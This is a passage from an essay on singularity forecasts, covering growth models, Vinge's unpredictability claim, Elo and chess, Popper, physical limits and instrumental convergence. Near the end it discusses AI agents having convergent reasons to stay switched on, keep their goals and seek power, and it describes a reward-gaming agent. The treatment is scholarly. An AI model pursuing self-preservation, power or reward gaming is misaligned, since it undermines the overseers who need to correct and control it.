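| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.8 billion | 14% |

In 1994 the world's population was still slightly above the formula's prediction, according to the mathematician Brad Willms in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* But the formula had stopped describing population growth long before then. The real growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved, according to David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). Growth in the 1960s had been faster than the formula required, and the extra people kept the total above the curve for another quarter of a century, which hid the failure from anyone who checked only the total.

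On the day before the end date, the formula gives about 62 trillion people, with roughly two square metres of land each, while the real number was a little over 8 billion.

Population growth slowed because women in most of the world had fewer children as living standards rose, not because of hunger. Von Foerster and colleagues had expected technology to keep feeding everyone, and warned that our great-great-grandchildren would instead be "squeezed to death". They wanted a control mechanism they called a "peoplo-stat" to bring the average family down to a little over two children. The world average is now close to that, mostly without the laws and taxes on large families that they discussed.

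### Kurzweil's curves and the choice of 2045

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) explains his forecast of technological growth as a chain of feedback loops. Each stage of an evolutionary process, whether in biology or technology, provides the tools for the next, so progress is exponential. As a technology gets cheaper, people also invest more in it, which raises the rate of exponential growth itself. Each method eventually reaches its limits, and then a new one takes over.

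His main example is the speed of computers per dollar. It doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. Over that time, engineers moved from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits.

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity is Near*, defines the Singularity as a future period when technological change will be so rapid, and "its impact so deep, that human life will be irreversibly transformed". He puts it around 2045 and expects computers to reach human-level intelligence by 2029. He kept both dates in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024).

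He says that growth will look "essentially vertical" to people who have not enhanced their minds, while remaining finite. He holds that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade. If the rate in 2000 is 1, it is about 11 in 2035, 23 in 2045 and 45 in 2055. Nothing special happens to the curve in 2045, so the mathematics has little to do with his choice of that date for the singularity. He also writes of a "knee of the curve", where exponential growth becomes noticeable, but the position of the knee depends on the scale of the graph, because every part of an exponential curve has the same shape once you stretch the axes.

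Even if the exponent itself grows exponentially, a quantity is still finite at every date. For example, one that starts at 10 might be about 520 at t = 1, 24 million at t = 2 and 10^20 at t = 3. Kurzweil preferred this kind of growth partly because it stays finite. In 2003 he said that it was hard to explain how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

So he had to choose the date on other grounds. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, summarises his reasoning on its page *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. He expected that by the mid-2040s the computing capacity built each year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today, and he judged that the changes of the early 2030s would not be profound enough. A billion is a round number, and if capacity doubles every year, changing the threshold to a million or a trillion would move the Singularity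 ten years earlier or later, respectively.

The law itself has had a partial test. Kurzweil reported in 2024 that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, after inflation. That amounts to between 13 and 14 doublings in about 18 years, or one every 16 months. In 2005 he had put the doubling time at about a year. The growth remained exponential, but its rate did not keep rising, since the doubling time did not shrink.

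One of Kurzweil's charts does contain a singularity, though he presents it as evidence of steady acceleration. It plots milestones such as the first life, agriculture and the personal computer against the time until the next milestone. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the points lie near a straight line. Life began about four billion years ago, and the next milestone came two billion years later. The personal computer dates from about thirty years before the book, and the World Wide Web followed fourteen years later. In both cases, the next milestone came about halfway between the previous one and the present. If this pattern always held, infinitely many milestones would happen before the present, so the singularity would fall in the year Kurzweil drew the chart.

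A likely explanation is that people remember recent events better and list more of them. An author in 1900 might have drawn a similar line that ended in 1900. Kurzweil answers that fifteen different lists show the same pattern, but the compilers may all have shared this bias, since most of them worked within a few decades of one another.

In *The Singularity in Big History*, Korotayev and LePoire report that a simple function fits a series of events from the formation of our galaxy to the decoding of DNA, and that this function goes to infinity in about 2029. But they see no reason to expect an unprecedented acceleration then. They think the date marks an inflection point, after which the pace of change will slowly fall.

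### Looking for a singularity in economic data

The economist William Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for signs that computing was about to set off much faster economic growth. In his model, the outcome depends on how easily computers can replace other inputs, especially workers. If replacement is easy, firms buy more and more computing as its price falls, growth speeds up, and almost all income goes to the owners of capital. If it is hard, the scarce inputs limit growth however cheap computing becomes.

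This view of the singularity gives testable predictions. The forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?* summarises six tests by Nordhaus, the first two of which concern productivity and capital. Productivity growth should speed up as the singularity approaches, but it has been slowing. Capital's share of income should climb towards 100%, but in rich countries it is still well under half. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near, which the post takes to mean not before 2100. His data predate the current generation of AI systems, so they cannot show what those systems will do. The tests are still useful because economists can repeat them every year.

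Roodman's much longer series for gross world product, the value of everything people produce, begins in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people living on about $400 a year each, in 1990 dollars, for a total of $1.6 billion. By 2019 the total was $73.6 trillion. The early numbers are rough, but until 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so estimating output mostly means estimating population.

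Exponential growth fits this history badly, because the economy has tended to grow faster as it got larger. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) estimates that the growth rate is proportional to output raised to the power 0.55. Each doubling of the world economy therefore raises its growth rate by nearly half, and if this pattern continued, output would become infinite in finite time.

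Roodman hoped that adding chance to the model would make infinite output possible rather than inevitable. He borrowed methods that financial economists use to model randomly moving prices, so that a plague or a lucky invention could shift all later history. In one simulated history the economy exploded by 3000 BCE, and in others it had not done so by 5000 CE. But when he started the simulations from actual output in 2019, the chance of never exploding was about 1 in 10^69. The median date of explosion was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

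The 1 in 10^69 probability assumes the model is right. Roodman tested the model separately by fitting it to the data up to a given date and comparing its forecast with what happened next. Growth in the nineteenth century was faster than in almost all the simulations, and growth since 1990 has been slower and steadier than the model predicts. A simple version of his curve, without the random shocks, has the world economy growing at about 8.5% a year in 2026, while the actual rate has been about 3%.

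Roodman's results and Nordhaus's conflict less than they appear to. Both find that recent growth is not accelerating, and they disagree about how much weight to give the last century or two against the twelve thousand years before. Roodman concludes that the economy is less stable than its recent steady growth suggests and could collapse as well as boom, but he does not think output will become infinite. He also discusses an older model that treats the same history as a series of exponential phases, each faster than the last. That model does not predict infinite output either, though it implies that output might double in days in the next phase.

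Growth can accelerate because many people can use the same idea without using it up. A larger population can produce more ideas, and each idea benefits more people. Roodman illustrates this with an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and one unit of output. If all four inputs double, output quadruples, because there is twice as much labour, capital and skills, and technology makes them twice as productive. The economy reinvests its larger output, so in the next generation the inputs triple and output grows ninefold, from 4 to 36.

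For growth to run away, more output has to lead to more people, who then have more ideas. Tom Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's, makes this point in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*. In the models he finds most plausible, new ideas get harder to find, so a steadily growing population gives only steady growth. For most of history, extra output also raised the population, which can make growth accelerate. This stopped once richer families started having fewer children.

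### Growth curves bend when something runs short

Many critics object to all such forecasts, arguing that no growth continues for ever. Bacteria in a dish grow exponentially until they run out of food. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the standard equation for growth with a ceiling as dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, where A is the growing quantity and K is the ceiling. When A is 1% of K, the second term slows growth by 1%, which is hard to detect in noisy data. Growth stops when A reaches K. So a good fit to past growth cannot rule out a ceiling or show where it is.

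A shortage can also reverse growth. Roodman added natural resources to his model and let economic activity use them up. Output exploded as before, then crashed when the resources ran out. He did not treat this as a forecast, since people can respond to shortages, for example by changing their sources of energy.

Kurzweil answers the objection by arguing that a new method takes over whenever an old one reaches its limit. This happened in computing, four times by his count. But he is generalising from a few cases in one industry, and the argument doesn't explain why a replacement must always arrive in time.

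A better reply is that if growth slowed because output stopped producing more people, machines that do research could restore the feedback loop, since money can buy more machines. The blogger Scott Alexander made this argument in an essay read aloud on the SSC Podcast (2019), and he credited most of the ideas to the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

Ord shows how it works in a standard model of research. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and L the amount of research labour:

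dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

δ measures how productive each researcher is. The power λ is at most 1 because researchers partly duplicate one another's work, and β is above 0 because later ideas are harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, growth is slower than exponential. But if AI systems do the research, the amount of labour is the number of computers multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so L grows along with A. With the number of computers held fixed, the power of A becomes 1 + λ − β. Suppose λ is 0.8. If β is 0.5, the power is 1.3 and A becomes infinite in finite time. If β is 1, the power is 0.8 and growth is slower than exponential, even with machines doing all the work. The argument therefore depends on whether ideas get harder to find slowly enough that β is smaller than λ.

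### Why the loop would have to take no time at all

Ord thinks that equations like this one make it look too easy for A to become infinite, because they treat improvement as continuous. In reality AI developers improve their systems in steps, and Ord calls the time each step takes the generation time. If it stays above some positive minimum, however small, only finitely many improvements can happen before any given date, so A stays finite no matter how large each improvement is.

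A true singularity requires generation times that shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers running on the computers they improve. Suppose the first doubling of speed takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so each doubling takes half as long as the last, and after four years the speed is infinite. If the times shrink more slowly, as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their sum grows without limit and there is no singularity.

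Generation times almost certainly have a minimum length. Engineers need time to build chip factories and train models, and Ord doubts that anyone could reduce these delays to zero. Money and electricity also limit growth. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) proves that if lenders cap how much AI firms can borrow and capital always has some cost, the firms' capital grows at most exponentially. It proposes checking such limits against data on chip factories, power supply and supply chains.

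Ord therefore expects an intelligence explosion, if one happens, to have several phases. Growth would start at the pace of human research and accelerate as machines take over more of the work and shorten the loop. It would settle into a much faster exponential once the loop can't get any shorter, and finally level off. This could still be a huge change, because progress would speed up greatly for a while and the ceiling might be far above human ability.

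A few years of growth data would not show whether a measure will become infinite at some date. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. This looks like the approach to a singularity, but if the pattern continues, the measure is finite at every date. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, which would be more informative than the shape of growth.

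Some measures can become infinite without anything dramatic happening. Suppose a machine makes one mistake in every 100 tasks, then one in 1,000, and eventually none. The average number of tasks between mistakes goes to infinity, but the machine has only become perfectly reliable at those tasks and may still be unable to do others. So a claim that AI progress is heading for infinity means little until someone says what is being measured.

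Forecasts of economic growth avoid that problem, and they differ widely. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested that growth could reach 30% a year or more by the end of this decade. Goldman Sachs estimated that widespread use of AI could add 7% to world output over ten years, while the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimates come to about 1.25% over the same period. At 30% a year the world economy would be almost fourteen times larger after a decade, so ordinary economic statistics should show within a few years whether Aschenbrenner was right.

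## Why a smarter mind might be impossible to predict

The growth forecasts don't depend on knowing what people or machines will do. An economist can correctly predict that output will double without naming any of the inventions behind the increase. Vinge's claim is about the inventions and decisions themselves. In his 1993 essay, he calls the Singularity a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". When he asks what would happen a month or two after it, or a day or two, he offers only an analogy with the rise of humankind.

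He did not set out his reasoning in steps, but it comes to this:

1. Technology will create minds much more intelligent than ours.
2. Those minds will then drive events.
3. Nobody can predict what a much more intelligent mind will do.
4. So people now cannot know what the future holds once such minds exist.

Vinge relied on hardware trends to argue that smarter-than-human minds would exist. To argue that they would drive events, he likened their advantage over us to our advantage over animals. Animals adapt and make inventions, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to try each change out in the world. People can try things out in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that run such trials faster still would outpace us as we outpace animals.

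Even if the machines arrive, this step may not follow. The physicist Michael Nielsen compared the relationship between superhumans and people to that between people and bacteria, which share the planet without either having displaced the other. Vinge granted in 1998 that the two might coexist, and even that we might mistake a superhuman mind for a force of nature, but he worried that some "second and third rate superhumans" would be stuck where we live.

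Most of the dispute is about whether anyone can predict a smarter mind. Vinge's first examples were writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to write specific stories about what technology may do. He wrote that they "felt an opaque wall across the future". They could once place the unknowable millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to it soon. Galactic empires had once seemed to belong to a post-human age, and now even interplanetary ones did.

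That is good evidence about novels. A novelist has to decide what a particular character says on a particular afternoon, which is among the hardest things to predict about anyone. Generals and insurers need much less detail, so they might still be able to make forecasts about a smarter mind.

### Faster minds and better minds

Vinge thought that most speculation about superintelligence was based on the wrong kind of mind, a human mind running on much faster hardware. He called this weak superhumanity. At a million times the speed of a brain, such a mind would have about 38,000 years of thought in two weeks, and Vinge guessed that it would burn out within a few weeks. He later put uploads, which are copies of human brains running on computers, in the same class if engineers only made them run faster. They would seem superhuman to outsiders, but he wrote that they "would not become much greater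 within themselves".

If a mind thought the way we do but much faster, nobody could forecast its decisions in time. But a historian with enough years could read its notes and follow its reasoning.

Strong superhumanity means a better mind rather than a faster one. Vinge found it hard to say what such a mind would be like, so he asked readers whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain a single human insight from a thousand years of "doggy living". He added that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first. He believed the best guesses about the world after the Singularity would come from thinking about strongly superhuman minds.

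The comparison assumes that some mind could be as far beyond us as we are beyond a dog. The economist Robin Hanson, who invited comments on Vinge's idea in 1998, as he describes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, was one of Vinge's sharper critics. Vinge summarised Hanson's objection as being that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. People can describe abilities they lack and reason about minds in the abstract, which dogs, as far as anyone can tell, don't do.

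Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this, only an intuition. He noticed that people he had talked to earlier mostly doubted that anyone could build a machine with human abilities, whereas Hanson's commentators mostly doubted that superhumans would be unknowable. He still leaned towards the strong version of his claim, but he had come to take a tamer possibility seriously. A superhuman's conscious mind might be not much deeper than a person's, with an enormous unconscious organisation working underneath it, so that it seems to have extraordinarily good intuition. People could talk to it. It might not explain its hunches, but human experts often can't explain theirs either.

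The theory of computation supports Hanson up to a point. Given enough time and memory, a general-purpose computer can run any program that another computer can run, and so can a person with a pencil and enough paper. We could therefore follow each step of any program, but we might not understand the result. Someone who worked through a chess computer's search by hand would see every comparison it made and might still be unable to say why the chosen move was good, except that it scored highest.

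### Three things "unknowable" can mean

When Vinge and his readers call the future unknowable, they can mean that we cannot forecast it, that we could not understand it if somebody showed it to us, or that our concepts do not apply to it. Next week's lottery numbers are unknowable only in the first sense, since nobody can forecast them but anyone can read them the week after. A dog watching its owner fill in a tax form is an example of the second, because it sees everything she does and understands none of it. If the future is unknowable in the third sense, even the beings who would shape the world after a singularity could not answer a question put in our terms.

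It is sometimes possible to predict what a mind will do without understanding it. A dog has no idea what an office is, but it may be waiting at the door when its owner comes home from one. Hal Finney (1998) made the same point about superhumans on the mailing list where the discussion continued. He wrote that we might be like ants to them and still predict some of what they do, as ants do with us.

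Vinge's essay contains all three claims. His image of an opaque wall is about forecasting, and his example of the dog is about understanding. Near the end he turns to concepts, and writes that the world after the Singularity would not fit "the classical frame of good and evil". He says this frame assumes isolated, unchanging minds that exchange little information, whereas later minds might copy and merge pieces of themselves. This argument does not depend on greater intelligence, since minds no smarter than ours could merge too.

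The argument that the future is unknowable also depends on a forecast. Vinge writes that a "central feature" of strongly superhuman minds will probably be their ability to communicate at varying bandwidths, some far higher than speech or writing. If he can know that much, the future beyond the singularity is not completely unknowable. He also expected some notions of ethics to apply in the new era, and believed that knowledge, memory and thought need never be lost.

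Hanson complained that the word "unknowable" had become "a mental block" for many people who would otherwise think seriously about the far future, and asked Vinge to rebuke them. Vinge stopped short of that, but replied that he enjoyed speculating about superhumans, and that if the change came slowly, such speculation would be a matter of life and death. He was confident of the milder claim that progress would be less knowable than before.

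### Unguessable moves and a predictable result

Chess is a good test of the premise that nobody can predict a smarter mind, because players have numerical ratings and every game has a result. In the Elo system, a player whose rating is D points above the opponent's has an expected score per game of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts 1 and a draw counts one half. With an advantage of 400 points the power of ten is 0.1, so E is 1/1.1, or about 0.91.

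| Rating advantage | Expected score per game |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |
| 1,200 | 0.999 |

As the gap in skill between two chess players grows, the result becomes more certain, but the weaker player does not get better at guessing the stronger one's moves. The weaker player can never guess them perfectly, since anyone who always foresaw Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue. In *Vingean uncertainty*, Yudkowsky points out that Deep Blue's programmers gave up the ability to foresee its exact moves when they built something that played better than they did, but they still knew it would try to win. He uses the term Vingean uncertainty for this condition, in which we become less sure of a mind's actions and more sure of where they will lead as the mind gets more capable.

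He contrasts Deep Blue with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. On each turn, you estimate how likely Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using your estimates. You then assign the same probabilities to both players' next moves, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

A simplified game shows how you can predict that a player will win without being able to predict its moves. Suppose a player must choose between two moves on each of ten turns. One is always good and the other loses the game, and you cannot tell which is which. You would give each move a probability of one half, whoever is playing. Deep Blue finds the good move every time and wins. RandomBlue, choosing at random, gets through all ten turns once in 1,024 games on average. With unlimited computing power you would see which moves were good, so you could predict Deep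 Blue's moves as well as its win.

A surprising move also means something different from each player. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found a better move than the one you expected. If RandomBlue makes one, it has probably blundered, and you can expect to win sooner.

Yudkowsky makes an exception for very simple, closed problems. Any attentive adult knows perfect play in noughts and crosses, so a superintelligence could not surprise us in that game.

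Deep Blue illustrates certainty about results less well than later programs, which champions now expect to lose to. In 1997 it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3.5 points to 2.5, according to *Chess and Informatics*, a history of computer chess from the University at Buffalo. By the Elo formula, that score corresponds to an advantage of only about 58 points, which is a rough figure because it comes from six games. Nobody could have been confident of the result beforehand. Cardiff University's *Leave it to the Machines?* (2023) recounts that Kasparov at first suspected cheating, after a move that looked human.

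### When nobody knows what the stronger player wants

This kind of forecast requires knowing what the player is trying to do. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky writes that he can predict the outcome of Kasparov's games because he knows Kasparov's goals. He also describes a friend driving him to the airport through a city Yudkowsky doesn't know. Yudkowsky cannot predict a single turn, but he can predict that they will arrive, as long as the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well and knows the roads.

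Without the first of these conditions, the driver's skill no longer reassures the passenger. A kidnapper who plans well and knows the roads is even less likely to end up at the airport than an incompetent one. A reader who commented on *Belief in Intelligence* made a similar point by comparing Kasparov with a pinball machine. If you know the chance of a left or right bounce at every pin, you can work out that the ball will reach the bottom. Knowing the chance of each of Kasparov's moves is not enough to predict the result, because you also need to know that he is trying to win.

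The rules of chess set the players' goal, but no rule sets a goal for history. Suppose an engine rated 800 points above you has a secret aim, which might be to win, to lose, to make the game last as long as possible or to get a knight into a particular corner. It will probably achieve that aim, but you cannot work out from its Elo rating which one it has.

Yudkowsky suggests that we could still predict some of what a smarter mind would do. He imagines that we find a giant alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables. We could guess that the pipes were hard so that they would keep their shape, and that the cables carried energy efficiently, without knowing what the energy was for. Some means are useful for almost any end, so we can expect capable minds to use them. But we could predict that a superintelligence will gather energy without knowing whether it will use that energy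 to run hospitals.

Competition between minds is a separate obstacle to prediction. The Elo formula predicts a clear winner only when one player is much stronger, and it gives equal players an expected score of 0.5 each. If the successors include several similarly powerful minds with conflicting aims, we could know all their aims and still not know which mind would prevail.

Even in the favourable case, the forecast is coarse. "Kasparov wins" fits a vast number of final positions, and someone who cares about one particular pawn learns almost nothing from it, since strong players sacrifice pawns. People asking about life after a singularity often want to know what will happen to particular things that could likewise be sacrificed.

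So nobody can predict a smarter mind move by move, but this does not show that the future is unknowable. It would be unknowable only if we were also ignorant of the smarter minds' aims or of the balance of power among them. Vinge himself once suggested that after the Singularity people might achieve any goal they could state, provided they could measure success, though he granted that Nielsen had found exceptions. This is a prediction about results, and it assumes that someone powerful wants to help.

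Each successor would face the same problem if it built something smarter than itself. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* extends the argument to agents that design other agents or rewrite their own code. Such a designer cannot go through its successor's future actions one by one, so it has to rely on a general statement, for example that the successor will check that an action serves their shared goal before taking it.

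### Popper's argument that nobody can foresee new knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper had reached a similar conclusion about ordinary human history. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued against historicism, his term for the belief that social scientists can find the laws of history and predict its course.

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
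2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper's argument depends mainly on the claim that we cannot predict future scientific knowledge, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". The blogger naimisha_forest illustrates this with the internet in *Can we predict the future course of history?* If you had known clearly in 1957 what the internet would be and how it would work, you would already have made the discovery. An article on Mises Wire describes predicting future knowledge as a contradiction, since knowledge that we already have is not future knowledge.

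This closely resembles the argument about Deep Blue, because anyone who could predict a discovery would already have made it, just as anyone who could predict the move could play it. Popper gave a more general version in the book's preface, where he argued that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can work out its own future results in advance. By the time it has done the work needed to get them, they are no longer predictions. This limit would also apply to a superintelligence, but Popper's reasoning leaves open whether a superintelligence could predict us.

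Popper rejected a law for history as a whole, which happens only once, but he accepted predictions that hold under stated conditions. Farnam Street, a website about decision-making, gives the example of a ceramic cup that will shatter if you drop it from more than two feet. The journalist Samuel Brittan therefore goes too far when he writes, in praise that Routledge prints on the book's page, that it "puts paid to all attempts at futurology".

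His argument also concerns the content of discoveries, and some of their effects are easier to foresee than the discoveries themselves. The computing power a dollar could buy grew exponentially for a century, although nobody in 1950 could have designed the chips of 2005. Other forecasts depend very little on new knowledge. For example, unless someone finds a way to create people who are already adults, the world in 2060 cannot have more 70-year-olds than it has 36-year-olds in 2026.

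Popper's argument makes the singularity's effect on forecasting largely a difference of degree. People in 1900 could not foresee nuclear weapons, although no superintelligence was involved in inventing them. How far ahead anyone can see depends partly on how fast important discoveries arrive. If a century's worth came every year, a forecast that would once have held for decades might hold for months. If the successors could copy people, as Vinge imagined, some of the safest forecasts would also fail, including the one about 70-year-olds.

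Popper's argument that we cannot predict future knowledge does not show that we could not understand it. Someone from 1957 who saw the internet could learn to use it in a week and grasp roughly how it worked in a year. If strong superhumanity is what Vinge suspected, no amount of explanation would let us understand a smarter mind in this way, which would be new in human history. The evidence for this is still mainly his analogy with a dog, which he doubted would reach human insight even if its mind ran much faster.

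People's aims have changed far less over history than their knowledge. A forecaster in 1900 who knew nothing of physics could still expect that the people of 2000 would want food, safety, status and children. The conditional predictions that Popper allowed often rest on expectations like these. We could not rely on them for minds with unfamiliar aims, whether or not those minds were much cleverer than ours. If the successors were people who had enhanced themselves, as Vinge hoped, their aims would at least begin as human ones.

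## What could still be known about the time after

In July 1998, Hanson asked another member of a futurist mailing list whether forecasts about 2098 were no more accurate in 1998 than they had been in 1898. The other member thought they were no more accurate if a singularity came before 2098, because forecasters could then safely exclude only what breaks the laws of physics, and we know so little that this excludes hardly anything. Hanson answered that forecasters can do better than their ancestors without excluding anything, by giving a higher probability to what actually happens. In another message, he wrote that there is "a vast region of predictability" between a wind-up toy and something incomprehensible.

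To fill that region, Hanson needs facts about the future that hold no matter who runs the world. The laws of physics are the obvious place to start.

### Limits from physics

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the least heat a computer must give off when it erases information. One bit of memory can be modeled as a box holding a single gas molecule. The bit is 0 if the molecule is in the left half and 1 if it is in the right half. Erasing the bit means making it 0 whatever it was before, which can be done by pushing in a piston from the right until it has swept half the box. The molecule's collisions push back on the piston. If the temperature T stays constant, the push takes at least kT ln 2 of work, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. The work ends up as heat in the surroundings. Any device that used less work would violate the second law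 of thermodynamics.

At 300 K, roughly room temperature, erasing one bit takes at least 1.38 × 10^−23 × 300 × 0.693, or 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26 watts. A mind that used all of that power at that temperature could erase at most about 10^47 bits a second.

A colder machine could do better, because the energy needed for each erasure is proportional to the temperature. At 30 K the limit is ten times higher than at 300 K. But a cold surface radiates heat slowly, at a rate proportional to the fourth power of its temperature. To shed the Sun's whole output at 300 K, a shell around the Sun would need a radius of about 1.7 times the Earth's distance. At 30 K the radius would have to be a hundred times larger, almost six times Neptune's distance. Space is at 2.7 K, so a machine that dumps its heat there can exceed the room-temperature limit by a factor of at most about 110.

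A different kind of computer could avoid most of this energy use. Landauer's limit applies only to erasing, and in 1973 his colleague Charles Bennett showed that a computer can carry out any calculation without erasing anything. It keeps a record of every step, copies out the answer, and then runs the steps backwards, which leaves its memory blank again. Such a machine needs no minimum energy per step in principle, but it would have to run slowly to waste little energy, and correcting errors would still require erasing bits. So the 10^47 figure limits how many bits the mind could erase each second, but the mind might carry out a great many steps of reasoning for each bit it erased.

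The speed of light gives a more informative limit, because light takes about half an hour to cross the room-temperature shell. If the mind's parts ran a million times faster than a brain, a message from one side to the other would take more than fifty years of the mind's own time. We can therefore expect the parts of any mind that large and fast to make most decisions on their own.

People may be able to find more such limits before any superintelligence exists. For example, quantum mechanics forbids a machine that copies unknown quantum states. Michael Nielsen pointed out in 1998 that nobody noticed this until 1982, although the proof uses only facts physicists had known since the 1920s.

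Vinge suggested that some limits we think are fixed may be misconceptions. That is possible, but new physics can also add limits, as Einstein's theory did by setting a maximum speed that Newton's lacked. The greater weakness of using known limits to predict the future is that they are so high that they exclude almost nothing people worry or dream about. The Sun's output, for example, could power about 2 × 10^25 human brains at 20 watts each.

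### Means that suit almost any end

Physics limits what successors could do, but a forecast also needs some idea of what they will try to do. Some means are useful for almost any end, and in 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro used this idea to predict the behaviour of advanced machines. Whatever its goal, a machine will usually achieve more of it by continuing to exist, keeping that goal and acquiring more resources. Bostrom gave the idea its standard form in 2012. He claimed that certain intermediate goals make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. People call these convergent instrumental goals.

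Imagine a robot that can either switch itself off or enter a room with three doors, each leading to a different outcome. If you assign values at random to the four possible outcomes, including being off, the best one lies behind a door three times out of four. Most randomly chosen goals therefore give the robot a reason to stay on, even though staying on isn't part of the goal. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in 2021. The weak point is the assumption that goals are chosen at random. Engineers don't choose them that way, and if they mostly build robots whose goals are best met by being off, the three-in-four figure doesn't apply to those robots.

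Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that agents won't necessarily pursue something just because it is useful to them. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Anyone who predicts that machines will pursue power therefore has to show that the machines' other goals won't stop them. Predicting that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity requires showing a great deal more, which he thinks neither the informal arguments nor the theorems do.

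Some of his evidence is weaker than his argument. He told GPT-4o, a chatbot, to imagine it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that language models can identify what people would object to, but much weaker evidence of what a system would do if it had the power to choose.

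In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) thinks the claim that power is a convergent goal contains some truth but may have "limited predictive utility", because you often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing its final goals. For example, suppose a mind can have either a fleet of spacecraft or the trust of every government on Earth. If one option included everything the other offered, any mind would do at least as well by taking it. But neither does, so the better choice depends on what the mind wants to do.

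Tarsney adds that the claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. A mind that could have both the fleet and the governments doesn't have to rank them. Many proponents of the singularity expect successors in that position, so instrumental convergence may be a better guide to the time after a singularity than to the machines that come before it.

### Values, markets and selection

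Hanson asked his question about 2098 shortly before the debate he organised on Vinge's idea. He invited 34 people to comment, including Good, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the physicist Freeman Dyson. Thirteen people did, but Good, Minsky and Dyson did not. Vinge replied to the comments, and two weeks of open discussion followed in September 1998.

Bostrom made the fullest case for prediction in his comment. He called unpredictability a very strong claim, because it means that nobody could know anything about the world after the singularity, which is much stronger than saying that we know little about it now. If that were true, he argued, we would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, since we could not tell what our actions would lead to. He regretted that some people had made unpredictability part of the definition of the singularity.

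He then extended his point that anyone who knows the makers' values already knows a good deal about the future. Under his track hypothesis, the world moves towards whatever state contains the most of what the superintelligence values. A forecaster could draw up a short list of possible futures by listing the values that influential people are likely to hold when the first superintelligence appears and describing the future that each would produce.

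Bostrom's list of possible futures is short only if the builders succeed in giving the machine their own values. He saw this, and wrote that a superintelligence could just as well turn the universe into park benches, although he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build one like that. Later small-scale cases make such mistakes easier to imagine. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded for keeping down the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Thorstad doubts that errors like this would become catastrophic in more capable systems, but even moderate ones would add futures to Bostrom's list that nobody had thought of.

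Bostrom also expected that if several independent agents compete, part of their behaviour can be predicted from economic rationality. An economist can say that a seller who charges far more than rivals for the same goods will lose customers, without knowing what the seller plans to do with the money. Predictions based on natural selection require even less information. Suppose one mind and its copies double in number every year, while a million other minds have no interest in copying themselves. After twenty years, most minds will be of the kind that copies itself. Both arguments require competition, and Bostrom suspected that there might be only one agent, which could fix prices and forbid copying.

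The philosopher Max More argued on economic grounds that change would be gradual. A superintelligence would need money, the results of experiments and the cooperation of slower people and firms, so he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". His argument holds only while those people and firms have something it needs. Vinge thought that superhuman beings would soon have their own infrastructure and would not depend much on whoever stayed behind.

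In his own comment, Hanson denied that there was a sharp horizon. He expected our view of the future to fade gradually into a "fog of possibilities", as it always has. He also pointed out that groups already understand things that no single member does, so humanity's understanding is not limited to what one person can grasp.

The debate did not settle the matter, partly because it was hard to keep the discussion on one claim. In the posts that Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) exchanged that month, Hanson gave up after ten days. He concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come when superhumans arrive, and that Vinge would not elaborate on or defend his opinions about how fast the changes would come.

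Hanson later tried to show what a proper forecast would look like in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a world of uploads, which he calls "ems". He assumes that engineers learn to scan a brain and run it on a computer before they learn to build human-level machines any other way. He doesn't need to assume that anyone understands how the copies think, because they would think like the people they came from. He then uses standard results from physics, economics and other social sciences to work out what follows.

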